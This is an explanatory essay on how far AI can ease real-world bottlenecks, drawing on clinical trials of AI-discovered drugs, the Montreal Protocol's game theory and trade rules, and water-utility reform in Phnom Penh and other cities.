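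In a ProMarket article, Santoro (2026) reports the consulting firm's estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. The estimate assumes that AI-designed drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3. The gain comes from Phase 1, where a trial costs about $4 million on average, compared with $13 million in Phase 2 and $20 million, and often far more, in Phase 3.

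Santoro's explanation is that a drug can fail in two ways. The molecule may not attach to its target or the body may not tolerate it, or the target itself may be wrong, because blocking that protein does not change the disease. AI learns the chemistry well because chemists know the rules that govern molecules and have a great deal of data about them, but biologists know only fragments of how most diseases work. This explanation fits the record so far, although ten trials are too few to establish it.

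Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most interesting case because AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Santoro reports that Insilico can go from a target to a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, compared with the traditional four to six years.

Insilico then tested rentosertib on 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. With three dosing schedules and a placebo, each group had only about 18 people, so chance may explain part of the difference. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres.

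Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the drug company Takeda, is closer to approval. Dermatology Times' *Phase 3 Results Signal a New Era for Oral Targeted Therapy* (2026) describes two large trials that randomly assigned patients to zasocitinib, a placebo or an older pill called apremilast, without patients or doctors knowing who was getting which. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on the placebo. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in a separate trial against Sotyktu, the pill with the disappointing sales, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. The FDA expects to decide in March 2027.

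How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is less clear. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. Sotyktu already blocked the same protein, TYK2, so the discovery was a better molecule for a known target. Santoro thinks AI is good at that part of the job.

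Some AI drug programmes have failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its leading programme in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last. As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. Trials take so long that the lack of approvals reflects when the companies started more than how good their drugs are.

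### Trial time set by biology and trial time set by rules

The rentosertib trial will treat each patient for one year, but its organisers do not expect the main results until October 2029, three years after the first dose. Recruitment probably accounts for much of the extra time, since patients join over many months and the last to join still needs a full year of treatment. The length of treatment is also partly a choice, since the earlier trial found a difference after 12 weeks, but a brief improvement is of limited use to people whose lungs go on scarring for years.

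Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years to go from compound to regulatory decision, although its effect on the skin is visible within 16 weeks. Trials of that length could be run one after another in about a year. The rest of the time went on recruitment, longer follow-up for safety, preparation, analysis and regulatory review. A better-designed molecule would shorten only some of these.

Amodei thinks that better drugs would speed up trials a good deal, because much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. Drugs with larger effects do need smaller trials. Suppose 40% of patients improve on a placebo. A trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 45%. If the drug raises it to 80%, a little over 20 people in each group are enough. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs with large benefits, and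 Amodei cites the nine months it took to approve the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines.

Safety is harder to establish in a small trial. Researchers have to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. They can accept more uncertainty when the disease is deadly, but many of the drugs people hope for, such as treatments to slow ageing, would go to healthy people for decades.

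Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers can study it in an unusually good animal model, rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. As a result, Teslo reports, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. If choosing good drugs were the main difficulty, companies should be rushing to develop more.

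Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a typical Phase 3 osteoporosis trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Even if a drug prevented every fracture, researchers would have to wait for enough fractures in the comparison group to prove it. Companies have other reasons to avoid osteoporosis, such as competition from existing treatments, but the case still shows that better predictions about which drugs will work do not by themselves bring in the money to test them.

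In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei estimates that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European approval systems, and warns that AI will produce more candidates than regulators can handle. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer methods in place of some experiments, so that companies can use these methods as soon as they work. His examples include predicting whether a drug is toxic, which could avoid tests on several animal species, and choosing doses by computer, which could reduce the number that a trial has to compare.

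Some of his proposals would change how regulators judge whether a drug works. A "synthetic control arm" replaces some or all of the placebo group with data from other patients. This reduces the need to recruit people who will not receive the drug, but the comparison is fair only if the other patients were as ill as those who receive the drug and had equally good care. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure.

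Amodei also wants new surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is an early sign, such as bone density, that stands in for the result patients care about, such as fewer fractures. A good one could save years, but relying on a bad one can kill patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed certain to help because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. In a later large trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the roughly 750 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of a similar number on the placebo.

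Amodei accepts that reform must not let in "snake-oil drugs". He expects some of the extra safety to come from the AI-designed drugs, but regulators cannot rely on that before they have seen it. Asking regulators to set standards in advance is easier to defend, because a computer method would still have to meet those standards before it replaced an experiment.

Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly. Better predictions need more human data, which come from trials, so the AI can improve only as fast as the trials run. She would start by speeding up the small early trials, where researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body. In Australia, most of these can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the United States, the company usually has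 to apply to the FDA as well. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian trials start about twice as fast, though this comes from informal interviews.

Faster trials also change which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites 2015 research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumours. The same research estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Rules about evidence can therefore affect how many drugs people try to discover. Jones's model doesn't include this effect because he takes the research budget as given.

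Even a surrogate endpoint that everybody wants can take years to establish. Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames an unnecessarily long and opaque approval process, and free riding among the companies that held the data, since a validated surrogate would help all of them, whoever paid for it. AI could help find such markers and analyse the combined data, but the companies would first have to agree to share it.

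## The ozone layer: how science, substitutes and trade rules produced agreement

The drug companies that each waited for another to pay for a better surrogate endpoint were free riding on a small scale. Governments faced the same problem over the ozone layer in the 1970s and 1980s and largely solved it.

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Most of it lies in a layer 15 to 35 kilometres above the ground. When this layer thins, the risks of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage rise, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaty. The main cause of the thinning was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs last for decades and spread around the planet, so a country that gives them up pays the full cost of doing so but shares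 the benefit with every other country.

### A game for ten countries

Suppose each of ten countries can pay 6 to give every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten act, each receives 10, pays 6 and gains 4. But a country gets back only 1 from its own action, so acting leaves it 5 worse off whatever the others do. If only seven act, they gain 1 each, while the three free riders gain 7 each. Promising to act does not solve this, because each country would do best by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs.

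A new technology that cuts the cost of acting to 2 raises the joint gain to 8, but a country still loses 1 by acting. If the cost falls to 0.9, each country acts in its own interest. A treaty can get each country to act even at the old cost of 6 if a country that stays out loses more than 5, for example in trade.

| Situation | Gain to each country if all ten act | Effect on one country of acting instead of staying out |
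|---|---|---|
| Acting costs 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Acting costs 2 | 8 | −1 |
| Acting costs 0.9 | 9.1 | +0.1 |
| Acting costs 6, and staying out brings a penalty of 5.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

So a new technology can double the value of cooperation without changing what any self-interested government does. This matters for forecasts about AI because forecasters often assume that a cheaper solution will make agreement easier.

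A trade penalty also works only if enough countries impose it. Suppose a country loses 5 by joining a treaty, while an outsider loses 1 for every member that stops trading with it, and ignore what the members lose from the reduced trade. With four members, an outsider loses only 4 by staying out, so it doesn't join, but with six members it loses less by joining. No country wants to join first, but once six have joined, the rest have a reason to follow. One solution is a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it.

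### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. It can then repeat the process, destroying about 100,000 ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland reasoned largely from known reactions, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

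Some countries acted on the hypothesis alone. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap, so this part of the problem resembled the game at a cost of 0.9. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and electronics cleaning, and by the mid-1980s world production was growing again.

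In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem but did not limit any chemical. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models lacked reactions that take place on the surfaces of clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere.

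The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limits on CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. The benefit to the country would be $1,373 billion if it acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined a treaty. Most of the benefit came from skin-cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, which are hard to forecast or to value in money. But even if the agency had overstated the benefit of acting alone sixtyfold, it would still have exceeded the cost. Consultants to the Canadian government estimated in 1997 that the global benefits were roughly twice the costs, before counting any lives saved.

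So the United States was in a different position from a country in the game at a cost of 6. Its difficulty was that other governments expected to gain less than it did or had more to lose. European producers exported a large share of their CFCs, and China and India planned to make many more refrigerators.

Chemical makers changed their position over the same years. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, though they accounted for only about 2% of its sales. It fought regulation in the 1970s and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also expected new limits at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too.

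On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Its members agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, with ten extra years for poorer countries. The treaty would take effect only after 11 countries that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals had ratified it. Members could later tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without a new round of ratifications. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

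### Trade rules and a fund for poorer countries

Members of the treaty had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop selling to them. They also had to stop importing non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its suppliers and its export markets. Members had their own reason to carry out this threat, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

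Trade rules alone might have forced poorer countries into a treaty that left them worse off. Suppose that five rich countries in the game gain 1.5 each time a country acts, and five poor ones gain only 0.5. If all ten act, at a cost of 6 each, a rich country gains 15 − 6 = 9, but a poor one gets 5 − 6 = −1. If each rich country then pays 2 to a poor one, the rich gain 7 and the poor gain 1, so universal action benefits everyone. A poor country would still do 3.5 better by staying out while the others acted, even though it would lose the payment, but the trade penalty removes that incentive.

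China and India, then home to more than a third of the world's people, refused to join on the original terms. In 1990 the richer members created the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The full $240 million was about 0.01% of the $2,202 billion that the American estimate attributed to other countries' participation.

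The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund's work from 2027 to 2029. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest carries over from earlier years.

### How much credit science, substitutes and treaty design deserve

Science was certainly necessary for the agreement, since nobody can see or feel the ozone layer thinning, and official accounts tend to credit it. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2025), describes the recovery as "driven by science", and Geographical quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres: "when nations heed the warnings of science, progress is possible". But governments had Molina and Rowland's hypothesis for 13 years before they signed the Protocol, and they signed it before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole. Aircraft were still flying into the hole from Chile in the month of the signing, and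 their measurements, which showed ozone falling where reactive chlorine rose, came out only afterwards.

Science explains why the treaty was tightened better than it explains why countries first agreed to it. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes. Within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Another popular explanation, that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted a law that would make everyone buy them, overstates how ready the substitutes were. Some European officials suspected DuPont of this at the time. Chemists already knew of HFC-134a, the gas that later replaced CFCs in most refrigerators and car air conditioners, but no company sold it in bulk until about 1990. Producers first had to find a cheap way to make it, test it on animals for years and build factories. Better reasoning might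 have shortened the search for a manufacturing process, but it could not have replaced the tests. Companies also had little reason to begin while customers could go on buying cheaper CFCs, so they needed the treaty to create a market for substitutes, even though the treaty itself depended on a realistic prospect of having them.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, credit the trade restrictions, which they call a good example of "strategic enforcement". Their effect is hard to measure, because countries don't have to impose the restrictions if the threat works. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the treaty required it, much as one would expect if they were acting in their own interest.

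The best evidence that the trade rules worked comes from Taiwan. It could not join the treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it could not receive money from the fund. It followed the rules anyway to protect its exports. This is only one case, but neither leadership nor payment can explain Taiwan's compliance. Self-interest probably explains most of the early cuts in rich countries, while trade rules and money did more to bring in the rest of the world.

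### Recovery and the gaps in the treaty

Every country has now ratified the Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 international assessment projected that, if policies stay the same, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

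The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence about the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept very cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

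The ozone layer is also now expected to recover later. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* explains that in 2006 scientists expected ozone-depleting chemicals to return to their pre-1980 level in 2049, but by 2022 the expected date was 2066. Part of the 17-year difference comes from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, and the rest comes from unexpected emissions, including leaks from old equipment and from legal production.

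Much of that legal production is for feedstocks, chemicals that factories convert into something else, such as plastics. Production of ozone-depleting substances for other uses has nearly ceased worldwide, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026). Governments exempted feedstocks because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline, according to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026). Production has risen instead, and scientists now think that about 3.6% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues calculate that leaks at this rate could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

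Industry replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to reduce them too. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

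Measurements of the air help members enforce all these limits. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after. Many regions still have too few monitoring stations to detect a similar violation. At the November 2026 meeting, governments acknowledged the gap but could not agree on the terms for countries that would host new stations. There is also an unexplained difference between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount of this very potent greenhouse gas that instruments find in the air. AI could help trace gases to their source, but governments still have to allow the instruments on their territory.

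### Agreement in the face of a known danger

The negotiators in Montreal did not know of an exact amount of chlorine that would bring disaster. If they had, it might have discouraged free riding in the same way as a trade penalty. Suppose in the original ten-country game, a catastrophe makes every country lose 20 unless all ten act. A country that stays out while the other nine act saves 5 but loses 20, so it would rather act, as long as it trusts the others to act too.

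Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea with 500 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gases. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every student lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Then they all bought their chips at the same time.

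With the threshold at exactly 150, fifteen chips each are just enough. A student who buys one chip fewer saves €0.95 (the €1 price minus the lost €0.05) but triggers the €15 loss. In the other versions, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range after everyone had bought their chips. If the range is 20 chips wide and the group has bought enough to be safe, buying one chip fewer adds a one-in-twenty chance of the loss, which costs the student €0.75 on average. That is less than the €0.95 saved, so withholding the chip pays. It pays whenever the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

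| Threshold | Average cost to a student of withholding one €1 chip, to save €0.95 | Groups out of ten that certainly avoided the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

The results changed sharply where the theory predicted. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the 140–160 version, every group suffered the loss. The cost of safety does not explain these failures, because even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, a group that bought every available chip would have finished with €30 each, compared with €16 each if nobody had bought any.

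Barrett and Dannenberg had found earlier, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), that uncertainty about the size of the damage did not undermine cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay did. Governments usually don't know the odds of each possible threshold either, and in another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, players who did not know those odds did especially badly.

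Games that students play once for a few euros are a poor model of negotiations between governments that last decades. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore had groups of six play for ten rounds, and gave some groups better information about the threshold halfway through. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed at least that much. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three of ten groups contributed $120 or more. This rose to four of ten with a warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and to seven of ten with one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132. With so few groups, chance could explain the rise from three to seven, although the narrower warning clearly increased what groups paid in the later rounds.

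The same researchers then tested a more demanding threshold with 750 people in groups of five (Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*). Every group succeeded when it knew it had to give up half of its money, but only 64% did when the known threshold was three-quarters. Other groups started with a lower, uncertain threshold and learned halfway through that the real one was close to the higher level. Only 36% of them reached it, even with a very precise warning. Knowing exactly where the danger lies is less useful when avoiding it is expensive or the warning comes late.

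### Knowledge that may come too late

Better knowledge can therefore change a coordination problem by revealing a benefit large enough for some countries to act alone, as it did for the United States. It can also make acting cheaper, expose cheating or show where a threshold lies. But a partial improvement may achieve little. If scientists narrowed the threshold's possible range from 100–200 chips to 125–175, the range would still be about three times as wide as the limit for the safe outcome to hold in Barrett and Dannenberg's model. That limit depends on the stakes, and if the potential loss were €95 instead of €15, even the original range would be narrow enough.

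Researchers may be unable to narrow the range enough for real dangers. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence from the distant past that the polar ice sheets could become unstable at between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. Researchers cannot find the exact point by experiment, so they look for early signs of an approaching threshold, such as a system taking longer to recover from small disturbances. AI might find fainter signs in the same data and build better climate models. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that such signs can give false alarms or fail to appear, and Hurlstone and colleagues suspect that they may become precise only when a threshold is very close.

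Players in these experiments also believe the range that the experimenter announces. A forecast from scientists, or from an AI system that another country may own, could change what governments expect of one another only if they accepted it. A trade penalty does not depend on such a forecast, and governments agreed on one in 1987 without knowing how much chlorine the ozone layer could withstand.

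## City water supply: known technology held up by politics and weak institutions

A city can clean and pipe its own water without a treaty, whatever other cities do, and its residents keep nearly all the benefit. Engineers have known for more than a century how to filter water, chlorinate it and deliver it under pressure. Yet in many large cities the taps run for only a few hours a day, and some districts have no taps.

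The political scientist Francis Fukuyama heard an engineer at a leading AI firm predict that artificial general intelligence would soon bring clean drinking water to cities that lack it. Fukuyama replies that the obstacles are political and social. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, businesses object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. Many cities also have "water mafias", who buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who gets in their way. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them".

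In *What AI Hypists Miss*, an essay from March 2026, Fukuyama adds that development banks have been willing to pay for water projects in South Asia, so the problem isn't simply a lack of money either. The essay divides policy into three circles, which Orange Pill Wiki's *The Three Circles of Policy* summarises as finding the problem, finding the best solution and implementing it. Fukuyama thinks intelligence helps with the first two but does little for the third, because a language model cannot negotiate with the people affected or raise money. In *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, an interview with Mounk, he gave the example of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, where criminal gangs control much of the water supply and he considers the government too weak to enforce the law against them.

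Most of these obstacles are a lack of will or an implementation bottleneck. But Fukuyama also writes that we lack "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X", and such a plan is partly knowledge. The best way to find out how much knowledge was missing is to look at a city that succeeded with ordinary technology.

### How Phnom Penh fixed its water supply

In 1993 Cambodia was recovering from civil war, and the water utility in its capital, Phnom Penh, was corrupt and bankrupt. It produced only 65,000 cubic metres of water a day, 45% of what its plants had once supplied, because it lacked electricity, chemicals, money and qualified staff, according to Global Water Partnership's *Cambodia Sharing the Reform Process*. Country Water Actions' *Cambodia* (2009) compares the utility before and after its reforms.

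| | 1993 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Water that leaked, was stolen or went unbilled | 72% | 6% |
| Share of the city covered | 25% | 90% |
| Share of billed money collected | 48% | 99.9% |
| Hours of supply per day | 10 | 24 |
| Connections | 26,881 | 147,000 |
| Staff per 1,000 connections | 22 | 4 |
| Production capacity, cubic metres per day | 65,000 | 235,000 |
| Finances | Heavy subsidy | Full cost recovery |

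In 1993 the utility billed for 28% of its water and collected 48% of what it billed, so customers paid for about 13% of the water it produced. By 2006 they paid for about 94%. Capacity grew 3.6-fold over the same period and the share of water billed grew 3.4-fold, so stopping leaks and theft raised revenue about as much as all the new treatment capacity did.

The utility's director, Ek Sonn Chan, and two colleagues describe starting in a circle in which poor service gave people little reason to pay, and without payments the utility could not repair anything. Suppose a household would pay $4 a month for water that flows all day, but not for water that comes at random, and the utility can keep the water flowing only if 70% of households pay. If 48% pay, the service stays bad and the other 52% have no reason to start paying. If everyone paid, nearly everyone would be better off. This is a coordination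 bottleneck within one city, and even good service does not fully solve it, because a household that can get water free will still be tempted not to pay.

According to *Phnom Penh Water Supply From Devastation to Leadership* (Ek, Vermersch and Vaughan, 2012), the utility broke the circle by giving priority to restoring pressure in the pipes, reducing losses and collecting bills. Donors paid for the first repairs, before customers had any reason to pay. Ek told LAist that in 1994 he had to negotiate with international funders for five days to get $10 million, because the utility's record was so bad. The utility received grants at first and took out loans once it could repay them.

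Ek also began by firing corrupt and incompetent staff, apparently at great personal risk, according to *Water supply in Phnom Penh*. The utility then set out to put a meter on every house. *On tap* (McPherson 2013) recounts Ek's story of a three-star general with 30 bodyguards who had a water connection but no meter. By Ek's account, the general threatened him with a gun, and the utility cut off the general's water until he gave in. Prime Minister Hun Sen backed the policy, and in 1996 the government gave the utility control over its own staff and budget.

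Some of the opposition on Fukuyama's list was weaker than it looks. The utility had about 590 employees in both 1993 and 2006 (staff per 1,000 connections multiplied by the number of connections). It became more than five times as productive by adding customers, so it could fire corrupt workers without shrinking its workforce. Many poor residents also had no reason to oppose the new bills. LAist describes a 60-year-old woman, Khive Thol, who used to pay a dollar a day for dirty water from a truck and now pays about $4 a month for a tap at home. The people who lost were those who had been getting free water and those who sold it from trucks.

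So Fukuyama is right that Phnom Penh needed no new technology, but people did find ways to overcome the resistance. Their circumstances were unusually favorable, because the war had left few established interests in the utility, United Nations forces were in the country, and donors were eager to rebuild the country. The gains also need constant upkeep. Khen, Samaun and Long (2025), who work at the utility, report that losses have risen again as the city grows and the pipes age.

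### Cochabamba and Dhaka

Cochabamba, Bolivia's fourth-largest city, also needed money for pipes and a utility that could cover its costs. In 1999 the government gave a private consortium led by the American company Bechtel a 40-year contract to run the water supply. The consortium had to pay for a costly dam and tunnel project, and within weeks of taking over it raised prices by about 35% on average. Some customers' bills doubled. Residents had seen no improvement in the service, and many feared the company would also charge them for water from wells they had dug themselves. After months of protests, during which a 17-year-old was shot dead, the government cancelled the contract in April 2000. Five years later water was cheap again, but about half the city's people were still not connected to the water network.

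Phnom Penh's water utility made its main price increases in 1997 and 2001, after it had begun to repair the network and install meters. It dropped a planned third increase because collecting more of its bills already covered its costs. The order probably mattered, since people are more willing to pay for an improvement they can see. But the two cities also differed in other ways, including who owned the utility and who had to pay for the dam, so we cannot tell from two cases how much of the result came from the order.

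Even Dhaka is a less hopeless case than Fukuyama suggests. In 2017 the Asian Development Bank described how the city's utility had replaced pipes one district at a time, reduced its water losses and given legal connections to slums that illegal sellers had supplied. The bank had helped pay for this work, so it had some reason to present it favourably. The water that reaches many homes is also still unsafe to drink. Still, legal connections take customers away from gangs even if no one has defeated the gangs first.

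### What the reformers still had to find out

Reformers in Phnom Penh knew what a good water system looked like but knew little about their own. A house-to-house survey found thousands of registered customers who received no water, and thousands of households that received water but were not registered. Reasoning from the old register could not have corrected these errors. The World Bank's *Water in Circular Economy and Resilience* (2021) lists a new customer database, together with compulsory meters, among the first steps of the reform.

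Finding leaks also takes measurement. A utility can install a meter on the main pipe into a district and compare its reading with the total from household meters. Suppose 500 cubic metres flow in each day but the household meters record only 300, leaving 200 unaccounted for. If 6 cubic metres an hour still flow in at three in the morning, when almost everyone is asleep, that suggests leaks of about 6 × 24 = 144 cubic metres a day. The other 56 are probably theft or faulty meters. The method works only if the pipes are under steady pressure and the homes have meters, which is one reason to restore pressure first.

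Software could do this comparison for every district every night and learn which pipes are likely to burst next, but measured results from city utilities are scarce. Fortune (2024) reports that AI software helped a beverage plant use 3% less energy and 3% less water per litre of drink. A factory that already measures everything has less to gain than a city that loses most of its water, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI could save in a city like Phnom Penh in 1993. Dhaka may be a better test. The Korea Green Growth Trust Fund's *Leveraging AI for Water and Wastewater Management in Bangladesh* describes a project to prepare utilities there for AI, but the project held its opening workshop only in May 2026.

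Reformers also have to learn who will object, how strongly, and what would change their minds. An AI could make a good first guess by reading every newspaper and council record in a city. But a general who plans to refuse a water meter would not announce it, and a finance minister may not know what he will accept until someone makes him an offer.

Ek and colleagues wrote up Phnom Penh's method in 2012, partly because many utilities around the world were still in a similarly poor state. Many still are, even though they can read how Phnom Penh did it, so general instructions are clearly not enough.

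Personal help in using the recipe may achieve more. After Phnom Penh, Ek took charge of water supply for the whole of Cambodia. He reports in *Success in Urban Water Supply in Cambodia* that after three years of work with Japan's aid agency, all 13 public utilities in the main provincial cities were making a profit. The programme set standards, trained staff on the job and monitored their work, and Japan also paid for some construction. Profit doesn't show that the water was good, and Ek was describing his own programme. But the result suggests that part of what these utilities lacked was patient, competent advice, which AI could make much cheaper.

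### When a device can replace an institution

In 2008 the science policy researchers Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules for predicting when technology can solve a social problem. *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008) presents them as a guide for policymakers. First, the technology itself should contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. Second, people should be able to judge its effects by clear and fairly uncontroversial measures. Third, research is most likely to help if it improves an existing, standardised technical core.

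*Three rules for technological fixes* draws its main contrast between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. A vaccine works mostly inside the body, whichever nurse gives it. A reading method depends on the teacher, the class and the school, so it may succeed in one place and fail in another.

A piped water system does well on the second and third rules but badly on the first. A treatment plant reliably produces clean water, but whether clean water comes out of a tap ten kilometres away depends on pressure in the pipes, which depends on repairs, which depend on people paying their bills. Leak-detection software has the same weakness, because someone still has to dig up the street and fix the pipe.

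A device that cleans water where people collect it is much more like a vaccine. In a trial published in 2019, Amy Pickering and colleagues fitted shared taps in Dhaka with devices that automatically added either chlorine or, for comparison, vitamin C, so residents did not have to do anything. Diarrhoea affected 7.5% of young children in the chlorine group and 10% in the comparison group. The chlorine improved children's health without any reform of the utility or the police. But the devices did not make water cheaper or more plentiful, and someone had to keep refilling them.

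Other ways around a weak utility can add a coordination problem to the implementation bottleneck. When Jakarta's water system fell behind its growing population, people dug their own wells, according to GZERO Media's *Water scarcity can sink a city, says expert Tanvi Nagpal*. Each family got water without waiting for the government, but together the wells drained the ground beneath the city, which is now sinking.

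AI can still help, either by making the institution work better or by helping to invent something that depends less on one. Fukuyama's argument is mainly about the first approach. A cheap filter that lasted for years without maintenance would avoid many of the obstacles he describes.

### How quickly a water utility could use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of Fukuyama's case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve very quickly, because adoption will be slow.

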